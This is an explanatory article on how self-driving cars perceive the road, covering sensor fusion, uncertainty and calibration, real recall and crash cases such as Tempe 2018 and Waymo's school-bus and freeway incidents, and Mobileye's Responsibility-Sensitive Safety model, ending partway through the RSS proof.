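# Perception uncertainty in self-driving cars and the limits of formal safety guarantees

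## How a self-driving car builds its picture of the road

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver, using sensors to observe its surroundings and software to decide how to move through them. Such vehicles already operate commercially. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles by February 2026, and the trucking company Aurora runs driverless lorries between Fort Worth and El Paso in Texas.

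The software that chooses a self-driving car's next move relies entirely on a description of the road that other software assembles from camera images, laser and radar echoes, and stored maps. The description might include another car's position and speed, the point where a lane ends, and a red light. Engineers call it the *sensing state*, or world model. The sensors and software that produce it make up the *perception system*, and the software that decides what to do next is the *planner*. Formal safety models aim to prove mathematically that a car obeying certain rules will not cause a crash. These proofs are primarily about the planner and assume a correct sensing state, so their value on a real street depends on how the sensing state is produced and how it goes wrong.

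### One moment on the road

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling along a city street at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and another car is stopped in its lane about 50 metres ahead. To stop in that distance, the self-driving car needs only ordinary braking, at a steady 2.25 m/s² or so, but its software must first detect that something is there.

A self-driving car starts with raw sensor readings. A camera delivers a grid of pixels, 17 million of them in the imager on Waymo's newest vehicles. A lidar sends out laser light and measures the reflections to produce a *point cloud*, a set of three-dimensional points marking where the light bounced off surfaces. Radar takes more processing. The unit transmits a rapid series of radio chirps and samples the echoes. A Fourier transform along each chirp sorts the echoes by distance, a second transform across successive chirps sorts them by speed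 towards or away from the car, and comparing the signals at different antennas gives their direction. Most automotive radars then keep only the peaks that stand out from the background. The chipmaker NVIDIA put one frame from a long-range radar at 6 MB in raw form and 0.064 MB as a list of points, so this processing removes about 99% of the data before any other part of the car can use it.

In the next step, detection, neural networks trained on human-labelled examples search the readings for things that might matter and draw a box around each. Classification then gives each box a type, such as car, pedestrian or cyclist. The two usual scores are recall and precision, which Aurora (2021) explains with small examples. Recall is the share of real objects that the system finds. If nine pedestrians are on the road and it finds eight, recall is 89%. Precision is the share of its reports that are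 right. If it reports six parked cars and one is a dumpster, precision is 83%. Raising recall tends to lower precision, because a detector that accepts fainter evidence finds more real pedestrians but also reports more that aren't there.

No training set covers everything that can lie on a road, and a detector that recognizes only a fixed list of object types may miss anything else. Aurora therefore requires its software to account for every sensor return. When a box falls off a pickup truck, the software tags the unexplained points as a generic object, tracks it and sends its position to the planner, which stops the vehicle. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) describes a later version that also scores each unknown object by size, likely material and motion, because an 80,000-pound truck that swerves for a plastic bag is also dangerous. Outside El Paso, this version steered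 a truck around a charred trailer unlike anything in its training data. Aurora chose this example itself and does not report how often the method fails.

Tracking joins the detections into a history, usually with a *filter*. The filter predicts where each object should be by now, then moves that estimate part of the way towards the new detection. How far it moves depends on the errors that engineers have assigned to the prediction and to the sensor. Tracking also provides much of the information about speed, which is harder to estimate than position. Two position readings taken a tenth of a second apart, each with a typical error of 1 m, give a speed with a typical error of 14 m/s, which is too large to tell a stationary car from one moving with the traffic. The filter has to average over many readings, which takes time, or use a sensor that measures speed directly.

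By this point the software has detected a stationary, car-shaped object about 50 m away. It must then decide what that means for driving, a step called *scene interpretation*. The self-driving car should queue behind the object if it is a car waiting at a light, but queueing is useless if that car has broken down. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire. If the lanes beside it are clear, a purely geometric description would allow the self-driving car to drive past despite the fire. Waymo handles such cases with a vision-language model, a large network that has general knowledge about fires because it was trained on images and text together. It runs alongside a faster network that combines sensor data for immediate reactions. Waymo (2026) still described this arrangement in August 2026.

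The result is the sensing state. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, lists what this state contains. The static part includes lanes, kerbs, barriers, speed limits, rights of way, and anything that blocks the view, such as a fence beside a merging road. The changing part includes vehicles and pedestrians, each with a bounding box, a speed and an acceleration, as well as traffic lights, cones, temporary signs, police activity, and stray obstacles such as a mattress that fell from a truck.

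In Mobileye's design, the planner reads this description every 100 milliseconds, during which the car in the example travels 1.5 m. It considers up to about 10,000 manoeuvres of the kind a driving instructor might name, such as "stay behind that car, two seconds back". It calculates a path lasting perhaps ten seconds for each and picks the best. The car follows only the beginning of that path, because the planner decides again a tenth of a second later. The planner outputs an acceleration, here a negative one, and a controller applies the brakes.

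Because the perception system updates so quickly, many brief errors do no harm. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors point out that if the system misses a slower vehicle 100 m ahead in one cycle and finds it in the next, nobody in the car will notice. An error that lasts for many cycles is more serious, and tracking can prolong an error as easily as it smooths one out.

Newer systems separate perception and planning less sharply. Waymo's networks pass one another *embeddings*, long lists of numbers whose meaning the networks learn in training, and a single decoder uses them to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's own path. Waymo also keeps an explicit list of objects and road features, partly so that a separate layer of software can check each path before the car follows it. Checking any rule about safe distance requires an explicit distance, which embeddings do not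 provide.

### What each sensor measures well and badly

No single sensor supplies everything on Mobileye's list. In *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025) rated cameras, lidar and radar under different weather and lighting conditions, and the last three columns of the table below follow their ratings. Maps are a fourth source of information, though not a sensor.

| Source | Measures well | Measures badly | Rain | Fog | Night |
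|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, signs, lane markings, traffic lights | Distance; anything in glare | Poor | Poor | Medium |
| Lidar | Distance and three-dimensional shape | Colour and printed detail | Medium | Poor | Good |
| Radar | Speed and distance, at long range | Fine shape and type of object | Good | Good | Good |
| Map | Lanes, junctions and fixed signs, even out of sight | Roadworks and other recent changes; all moving objects | – | – | – |

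A camera judges distance poorly because its image is flat, and a small car nearby can cover the same pixels as a large one further off. A map can help. In Mobileye's design, the map stores each lane as a three-dimensional curve. The car works out where it is on the map, and software then places an object seen in the image at the matching point on the lane. This method can fail when the map is out of date. If a road crew moved a lane last night, the map still shows it in its old place until someone updates it.

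These ratings describe typical equipment, which is changing. Most lidars can measure an object's speed only by tracking it, but the lidar on Aurora's trucks measures speed directly from the frequency shift of the returning light, and has a range of more than 450 m. Waymo fits its cameras with cleaning systems against rain, grime and ice, and relies on lidar and radar where a camera's view is limited. Its cars also carry microphones, which can detect a siren and its direction before the ambulance comes into view. Wei and colleagues still rate lidar as the expensive option, but Waymo reports that lidar costs have fallen sharply over five years as carmakers have begun to put it in consumer vehicles.

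The car also uses data from each sensor to correct errors in how it interprets data from the others. A camera may pick up what looks like a real stop sign but is a reflection or part of an advertisement on the side of a bus. Waymo (2021) describes using lidar to detect such cases, since lidar records the shape of a surface but not the picture on it.

### Where the readings come together

*Sensor fusion* means combining readings or conclusions from several sensors into one estimate or decision. Designs differ mainly in how early they combine. Wei and colleagues describe the choice with three operations. An encoder E turns data into features, the learned numbers that a network computes on its way to an answer. A decoder H turns features into objects. A fusion step G merges whatever it receives. With raw data D₁ and D₂ from two sensors and a final output Z, the choice is the order of the operations:

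- Fusion of raw data: Z = H(E(G(D₁, D₂)))
- Fusion of learned features: Z = H(G(E(D₁), E(D₂)))
- Fusion of separate conclusions: Z = G(H(E(D₁)), H(E(D₂)))

Fusing raw data keeps the most information. For every object Aurora's tracker follows, a network cuts out the surrounding patch of raw lidar, radar and camera data and uses all of it to adjust the object's position, speed and orientation. The network refines objects that the system has already found, so raw fusion here helps more with tracking than with initial detection. The carmaker Rivian also uses early fusion for its cameras and radars, and plans to add lidar on future versions of its R2 model. Automotive Engineering (2024) reported Rivian's argument that once each sensor's software has reduced its readings to conclusions, no raw data remain to resolve conflicts between sensors. Raw fusion requires every pixel, laser point and radar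 return to be aligned in space and time, so a sensor knocked slightly out of position corrupts the combined data from the start.

Fusing learned features is the most common method in research, according to Wei and colleagues. Many designs do it in a shared *bird's-eye-view grid*, which divides the ground around the car into cells as seen from above. One network computes features from the camera images and another computes them from the lidar point cloud. Each places its features in the matching cells, and a further network uses the combined grid to detect objects. BEVFusion, a camera and lidar model from 2023, is a standard example. Laser points come with positions, but the software has to estimate distance before it can place camera features, and a wrong estimate puts them in the wrong cell. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) also warns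 that a fixed division into cells can lose local detail. Waymo's system, which is in service, also fuses learned features. Its sensor fusion encoder takes in camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces embeddings along with a list of objects, though Waymo's account does not mention a grid.

Mobileye divides its sensors into two *channels*, one with cameras only and the other with radar and lidar, and fuses their separate conclusions. Each channel has its own software, and Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* explains that each has to detect everything that matters and build a complete world model without help from the other. Volkswagen's self-driving ID. Buzz van, which runs on Mobileye processors, carries five imaging radars and nine lidars, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. A more modest way to combine separate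 conclusions is to match each object in a camera's list with one in a radar's list. NVIDIA's *DRIVE Labs Covering Every Angle with Surround Camera Radar Fusion* presents this as a way to learn what an object is from the camera and its distance and speed from the radar.

Surveys agree on the general trade-offs between fusion methods. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) credits late fusion with coping well when one sensor's data go missing but faults it for inconsistent decisions, while *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most of the recent camera-radar models fuse features as a compromise. However, sources define these labels differently. The 2026 survey classifies a model that joins camera and radar features after separate encoders as late fusion, but under the definitions of Wei and colleagues it is feature fusion. Comparing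 claims about "late fusion" therefore requires checking what each system combines.

### A worked example

Return to the stationary car. Say the camera software puts it at 54 m, with a standard deviation of 3 m, and the lidar software puts it at 50 m, with a standard deviation of 1 m. (The standard deviation is the typical size of the error. If errors follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds of them are smaller.) The textbook way to combine the two is to weight each reading by the inverse of its variance, the square of its standard deviation. The camera gets a weight of 1/9 and the lidar a weight of 1, so the camera contributes a tenth of the answer and the lidar nine tenths:

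0.1 × 54 + 0.9 × 50 = 50.4 m

The combined estimate has a variance of 1/(1/9 + 1) = 0.9 and so a standard deviation of 0.95 m. Adding even a poor second sensor improves slightly on the lidar alone.

The improvement depends on the two errors being independent. Suppose instead that they have a correlation of 0.8, meaning that when the camera reads too far, the lidar usually does too. A timing fault that affects both sensors could cause this. The variance of the same weighted average then gains a third term:

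0.1² × 9 + 0.9² × 1 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 × 1 = 1.332

The true standard deviation is now about 1.15 m, which is worse than using the lidar alone. The filter still reports 0.95 m, because it computes that figure only from the errors its designers assigned. It would report 0.95 m even if the camera had put the car at 80 m. The correlation here is 0.8, but with these two sensors, anything above about 0.19 makes the fused estimate worse than lidar alone.

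Comparing the sensors with each other is a weak check on their accuracy. If their errors were independent, the gap between the two readings would have a standard deviation of 3.2 m. At a correlation of 0.8, it is only 2.3 m, even though neither sensor is more accurate. An engineer who takes this closer agreement as a sign of accuracy will draw the wrong conclusion.

An engineer who knew the correlation could do better than either answer. The best combination then gives the camera a *negative* weight, about −0.27, and puts the car at 48.9 m, nearer than either sensor's reading, with a standard deviation of 0.79 m. The weight is negative because the errors move together and the camera's are three times as large, so a camera reading well beyond the lidar's suggests that both readings are too high. Few engineers would base a braking decision on knowing a correlation that well. An engineer who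 suspects a correlation but cannot measure it does better to keep the lidar's 50 m and its 1 m standard deviation.

Even 20 cm of unreported error at 50 m matters in the rare cases for which safety margins exist. Suppose the planner allows for the car ahead being nearer than estimated, with a margin that the error should exceed only once in a million readings. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.95 m, that margin is about 4.5 m. If the standard deviation is really 1.15 m, the error exceeds the margin about 47 times in a million.

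### Four kinds of error

A wrong distance is one of several ways the sensing state can fail. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua sort the failures into four kinds, which other engineers list under slightly different names.

A *missed object*, or false negative, is on the road but absent from the system's description. A *false object*, or false positive, appears in the description but doesn't exist, as in Aurora's example of software that mistakes a cloud of exhaust for an obstacle and makes the vehicle stop suddenly. In a *wrong measurement*, the system has found an object but misjudged its position, size or speed. In a *wrong meaning*, the system has found an object, and may have measured it perfectly, but misunderstood it, such as by taking a red light for a green one. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021)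 makes a similar division into uncertainty about an object's existence, its state and its class, and illustrates the last with a pedestrian classified as a cyclist. Class is narrower than meaning, because a system can classify a bus correctly and still fail to recognize that children are getting off it.

A small error in measurement can become an error in meaning. In an example from Mobileye's paper, a car travels at 30 m/s and a stopped vehicle stands 150 m ahead. If that vehicle is in the same lane and there is no time to change lanes, the car has to start braking at once at 3 m/s² or more. If it is at the roadside, hard braking is unnecessary. The two positions may be only 5 m apart. An error of that size is 3.3% of the distance, which would count as good in most tables of sensor accuracy, but it puts the vehicle in the wrong lane. Demanding accuracy to 10 cm at that range would be unrealistic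 with affordable sensors. Mobileye proposes measuring sideways position in lane widths, relative to the lane's centre line, so that the measurements are most exact where they affect the planner's decision.

Average error in metres can be a misleading measure of a perception system. A 15 m error in the distance to a vehicle far ahead may not affect what the car does, while a smaller error that places the vehicle one lane over may completely change the car's response.

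### Noise, ignorance and stated confidence

Because errors are unavoidable, a perception system should ideally estimate how reliable each of its conclusions is. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) notes that measurement engineers have largely stopped stating how close a result is to the true value, because nobody knows the true value. Instead, they give the range of values that the evidence can reasonably support. The paper proposes treating all perception the same way, including judgements such as whether a pedestrian is standing still.

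The uncertainty has two sources, which call for different remedies. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise in the measurement. A pedestrian 200 m away at dusk, half hidden by a parked van, may occupy a few dim pixels that fit several explanations equally well. A better sensor or a closer look may remove that doubt, but more training data will not. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the system has not learned, and it is largest in situations unlike its training data. For example, a pedestrian may be close and well lit but wearing a carnival costume that appeared in no training image. Adding relevant training data helps in this case, but a sharper camera probably does not.

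Czarnecki and Salay trace perceptual uncertainty to seven factors, most of which are either aleatoric or epistemic. Occlusion, distance and the sensor's own noise are mainly aleatoric. Gaps in the training situations, doubt about what the network has learned, and differences between training and use are epistemic. A sensor that has shifted on its mount since the training data were recorded is an example of the last. Two factors don't fit well in either category. Developers may not have settled exactly what counts as a pedestrian, and the people who label the images may disagree or make mistakes, so that the network learns their inconsistencies.

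Noise is easier to estimate than ignorance because it shows up in ordinary test data. Engineers estimate ignorance indirectly. One method in Czarnecki and Salay's survey trains a second network, an *autoencoder*, to compress and rebuild the training images. If it rebuilds an image from the road badly, that image is probably unlike the ones it learned from, and the car can rely less on its other conclusions about the scene. This method is imperfect because a scene that looks familiar overall can still contain something important and unfamiliar.

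A stated confidence is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. Of the objects that a detector reports with 90% confidence, 90% should be real, and a tracker's 90% ranges should contain the true distance 90% of the time. The filter in the worked example is not calibrated. Its 90% range extends about 1.6 m either side of the estimate, but with a correlation of 0.8 it contains the true distance only about 82% of the time.

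Calibration is measured as an average, so a detector can be well calibrated overall but overconfident in some conditions. For example, a detector might assign 90% confidence to every detection but be right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog. If six of every seven detections come in clear weather, it is right exactly 90% of the time overall and passes the test, even though its confidence in fog is 30 percentage points too high. Engineers can test fog separately if they think to do so and have recorded enough of it. They also need a separate test for missed objects, such as a pedestrian the detector fails to report, because the detector assigns confidence scores only to the objects it reports.

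## Why that picture is uncertain and incomplete

A car's picture of its surroundings can be wrong when something blocks the view, when an object is too far away or too close, or when the weather is bad or it is dark. The car may also meet something unlike its training data, or detect an object correctly but misjudge its meaning, which depends on the object's surroundings. Better sensors reduce some of these problems and more training data reduces others, but neither eliminates most of them.

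Accident reports and recall filings describe real cases. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles reports it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The form has separate fields for the defect and its cause, and robotaxi companies often leave the cause blank. Their descriptions of the defect and the remedy usually give some indication of whether detection, interpretation or planning failed.

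### Hidden areas

Cameras and lidar need a line of sight, and radar mostly does too. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off hours, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. In its summary, NHTSA does not attribute the collision to detection, interpretation or planning.

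Rough arithmetic shows how little time such a situation leaves. Suppose a child runs at 3 m/s from behind a parked vehicle, and the robotaxi's path begins 1.5 m beyond that vehicle's edge. The child reaches the path half a second after coming into view. A robotaxi travelling at 10 m/s covers 5 m in that half second, but needs about 7 m to stop even if it brakes instantly at 7 m/s².

A sharper sensor on the car cannot detect a child completely hidden behind an SUV. Sensors on lamp posts or other vehicles could shrink the hidden area, but only where someone has installed them. With more training data, the software can learn that children are likely near a school at drop-off time, which is a good reason to slow down, but it cannot learn that a particular child is about to run out. Because neither better sensing nor more data removes the uncertainty, the planner has to allow for people the sensors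 cannot detect.

### Range and resolution

A lidar's beams spread apart with distance. If neighbouring beams are 0.1° apart in both directions, they are 9 cm apart at 50 m, and a person 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall reflects about 110 of them. At 200 m the beams are 35 cm apart and the same person reflects about seven. Seven points are enough to show that something is there, but a signpost or a bin might produce a very similar pattern.

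Better sensors increase the distance at which this problem begins. Halving the angle between beams doubles the distance at which a person still reflects seven of them, but far enough away there will always be too few points. More training data cannot help distinguish two objects that produce identical readings, so the practical remedy is often to wait until the car is closer. That works only if the car is going slowly enough to act on the better readings.

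Detection can also fail when objects are too close. Zoox, another American operator, describes such a failure in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). In rare cases, a robotaxi that had stopped or was moving at less than 0.5 m/s could fail to keep detecting a person lying on the ground right beside it and then drive off. This kind of gap is easier to close than the one at long range, because the area beside a car is small enough to cover with extra sensors, and software can keep a record that a person was there a moment ago.

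### Weather and light

Darkness mainly affects cameras. Fog and smoke affect lidar more, because its light has to travel to an object and back. If smoke lets only 5% of light through a 50 m path, then 5% of 5%, or one part in 400, survives the round trip to an object 50 m away. Doubling the laser's power would extend its range by less than 6 m. Fog and smoke affect radar much less, but radar measures fine shape poorly, which matters at a fire scene with hoses, equipment and people on foot.

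On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with a remote operator guiding it, and firefighters set out cones, having placed none earlier. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no other event of this kind. It recalled all 105 affected vehicles in July.

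Zoox said its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which covers both detection and the car's response, and left the cause field blank. The remedy was a software update for detecting and responding to smoke, along with measures to keep vehicles away from active fires. These changes help the car recognize that its view is blocked and that it should stay out, but they don't let it see through smoke. More data can teach a car to recognize smoke it should avoid, but finding out what is inside the smoke takes a better sensor or clearer air.

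Bad weather can also leave a car uncertain about something it has detected correctly. Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) that on faster roads its vehicles might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. This was a planning failure because the fault was in the response. But the planner's task was hard partly because cameras and lidar mostly measure the surface of floodwater, while the danger to a car depends on the depth.

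### A limit that no software can lift

When areas are hidden, objects are far away or there is smoke, the sensor readings lack information that the car needs. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, proved that a lack of information sets an upper limit on how well any controller using the same sensors can perform, regardless of its design, training or computing power. One of their motivating questions is whether a car with only cameras, Tesla's approach, has a collision rate that no software could get below.

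Their result for a single decision uses two quantities. Score each outcome from 0 for failure to 1 for success. Let B be the best average score that a robot could achieve blind, by choosing one action without looking at its sensor. Let I be the *mutual information* between the sensor's reading and the true situation, which measures how much the reading narrows down what the situation could be. Then define a distance between two scores p and B:

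D(p‖B) = p ln(p/B) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − B))

Under the theorem, no controller can achieve an average score higher than the largest p for which D(p‖B) ≤ I. This limit is higher when the sensor provides more information or when the task is easy enough to do fairly well without the sensor.

For example, an obstacle is equally likely to be in the left or right half of the lane, and the car must steer to the other side. A car with no sensor succeeds half the time, so B = 0.5. If a sensor detects the correct side 90% of the time, I is about 0.37, and the largest p that satisfies the condition is exactly 0.9. No planner can succeed more than 90% of the time using that one reading. If the sensor provides no information, I = 0 and the largest p falls to 0.5, the success rate without a sensor.

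The hidden child is close to the case of I = 0. If the readings are the same whether or not a child is behind the SUV, the best the car can do is pick the action that works best on average across both possibilities. Driving past slowly is often a good choice. Majumdar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a row of five squares, with a goal in the middle and lava at the right end. The robot starts on a random square other than the lava and has five time steps. Moving left once and then right twice reaches the goal from every starting square, so the robot can succeed with its sensor switched off. That plan scores 3.425 on average, against a computed ceiling of 3.5 for a robot with a useless sensor. A poor sensor therefore matters much less when some cautious plan works everywhere than when the right action depends on the detail the sensor misses.

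A moving car gets more than one reading, so the paper extends the upper bound to a series of decisions by working backwards from the last. It also treats the outputs of several sensors as one long reading. An engineer can therefore raise the bound by adding a sensor that supplies relevant information, but not by further training.

The theorem does not settle the argument about Tesla. To calculate a ceiling, an engineer needs a model of the sensor's errors, the probability of each situation and a finite list of possible actions. All three were available for the lava problem, for a robot catching a ball, and for steering around obstacles with a depth sensor. Nobody has a complete list of the situations on a public road with their probabilities. For some driving tasks, the ceiling for cameras may be so high that it makes no practical difference. A real car may also perform far below its ceiling,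 because its software can fail to use information from the sensors.

### Unfamiliar situations and the Tempe crash

The software failed to use a good deal of the information it had in the first fatal collision between a self-driving test car and a pedestrian. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software recorded. The table below follows the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

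| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
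| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision course |

The car was travelling at about 20 m/s when its radar first detected Herzberg, roughly 110 m away. The lidar detected her at around 100 m, near the limit of its stated range. Under the braking limits Uber had set, the car needed about 42 m to stop, so both sensors detected her early enough. By the NTSB's figures, the car could still have stopped in time if, 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had predicted that she would keep walking.

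It failed to predict this because it discarded an object's previous positions whenever the object's classification changed. To forecast an object's path, the software combined those positions with a typical goal for the object's type, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle or bicycle in traffic. Without previous positions it had no evidence of sideways movement, so it predicted that Herzberg would stay still. When a classification lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the software assigned her a vehicle's or cyclist's goal and predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. She crossed nearly 8 m of road at an ordinary walking pace during those 5.6 seconds, but the software did not predict that she would be in front of the car until the last second and a half.

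She was also crossing away from a crosswalk, and Fortune (2019) quoted the NTSB's finding that the software's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

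The car's planning software made the outcome worse. When it calculated, 1.2 seconds before impact, that a collision was coming, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres, and Uber relied on the human operator to step in during real emergencies. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software started to slow the car only gradually, because it reserved hard braking for collisions it could still avoid. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit the pedestrian.

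NTSB investigators named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. They also criticized the system's failure to classify Herzberg correctly and predict her path, and its restrictions on emergency braking. These were problems of interpretation and planning, and the investigators found no sensor failure.

Better sensors would have made little difference in Tempe. Training images of people wheeling bicycles at night might have made the classification more stable. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, so that it can track an object moving across the road however the object is classified. This fix did not require anyone to anticipate a person wheeling a bicycle at night. Such a design makes unfamiliar objects less dangerous, and more training data reduces their number. But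 developers cannot collect examples of situations that nobody has thought of or encountered, and it is hard even to estimate how many of those remain.

### Meaning that depends on context

A stopped bus usually means the car should wait or go around, but a stopped American school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm means children may be crossing and traffic must stay stopped. A sharper camera adds little once the lights and arm are clearly visible. More examples and better rules help with meanings that developers know about, but each software change can break something that used to work.

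That is roughly what happened at Waymo in 2025. In one incident, as NHTSA described it, a robotaxi stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, passing close to students getting off and then passing the extended stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August that changed how its vehicles predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and after the change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and move off to clear the road. Waymo thus blames prediction and planning, although it left the report's cause field blank. The cars had detected the buses and were already stopping for them.

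Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles the following month. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. But its cars again passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and the NTSB is still investigating the cause. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query is not a finding of fault. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The later incidents may or may not have the same cause as the earlier ones.

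Roadworks pose a similar problem, because a few cones or a temporary sign can close a lane that the map shows as open. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its robotaxis drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven of its vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active work zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

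For Phoenix, Waymo wrote that the cars did not recognize the signs. This suggests a fault in interpretation, though the wording would also fit a camera that never picked up the signs. For the Bay Area, it blamed giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning fault and the second is a perception fault, and Waymo did not say which applied to which car. The cause field is blank here too. The remedy addressed both possibilities. The new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Slowing the car is useful even when perception is uncertain. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

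On 5 November, three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get past a California Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers use their vehicles to slow or hold traffic behind them. On 17 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced that it had barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that these operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones. The department did not say whether the incursions resulted from errors in detection, interpretation or planning. It will lift the restriction once Waymo demonstrates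 effective corrective action.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Waymo paused freeway service in its other markets as well and stressed that the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. Days later the company filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. According to The Machine Record, an online register of robot incidents, Waymo was still developing the remedy for closed lanes when it filed.

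## What a formal safety model proves and how perception errors enter it

Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is a prominent formal safety model that engineers have drawn on for IEEE 2846, a standard on how automated vehicles make decisions. RSS proves a narrower claim than "this car will not crash", and the proof assumes, among other things, that the car senses its surroundings correctly.

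### The rules and the safe distance

RSS starts from the duty of care in tort law, the principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this into five rules that any learner driver would recognize:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way. A green light does not entitle a car to hit one that is stuck in the junction.
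4. Take extra care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

Each rule then becomes a set of formulas. The simplest covers one car following another in a single lane. The rear car has to leave enough room to stop if the front car suddenly brakes, and RSS calculates that room for the worst case it treats as reasonable. The front car brakes as hard as anyone should expect until it stops. The rear car takes a moment to respond, happens to be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap between the two bumpers is

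d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v, the rear car's speed, and u, the front car's speed
- ρ (rho), the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car accelerates during the response time
- b, the least it brakes after that
- B, the hardest braking expected of the front car

The terms vρ and ½aρ² give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The next term is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

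Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 m while responding and 120.1 m while braking, about 135 m in total, and the front car stops in about 56 m. The safe gap is therefore about 79 m, which the rear car covers in 2.6 seconds. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the model, gives the same acceleration and braking values as an example but a response time of 0.3 s, which would shorten the gap to about 70 m.

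### The required response and the proof

Under RSS, a situation is *dangerous* when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. The rear car must then make a *proper response*. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off again while the gap is unsafe.

The proof that this car never hits the one in front works by induction. It divides the journey into stretches that begin and end with a safe gap, and shows that no stretch contains a collision. The first stretch begins when the car sets off, which the rules allow only if the gap is safe.

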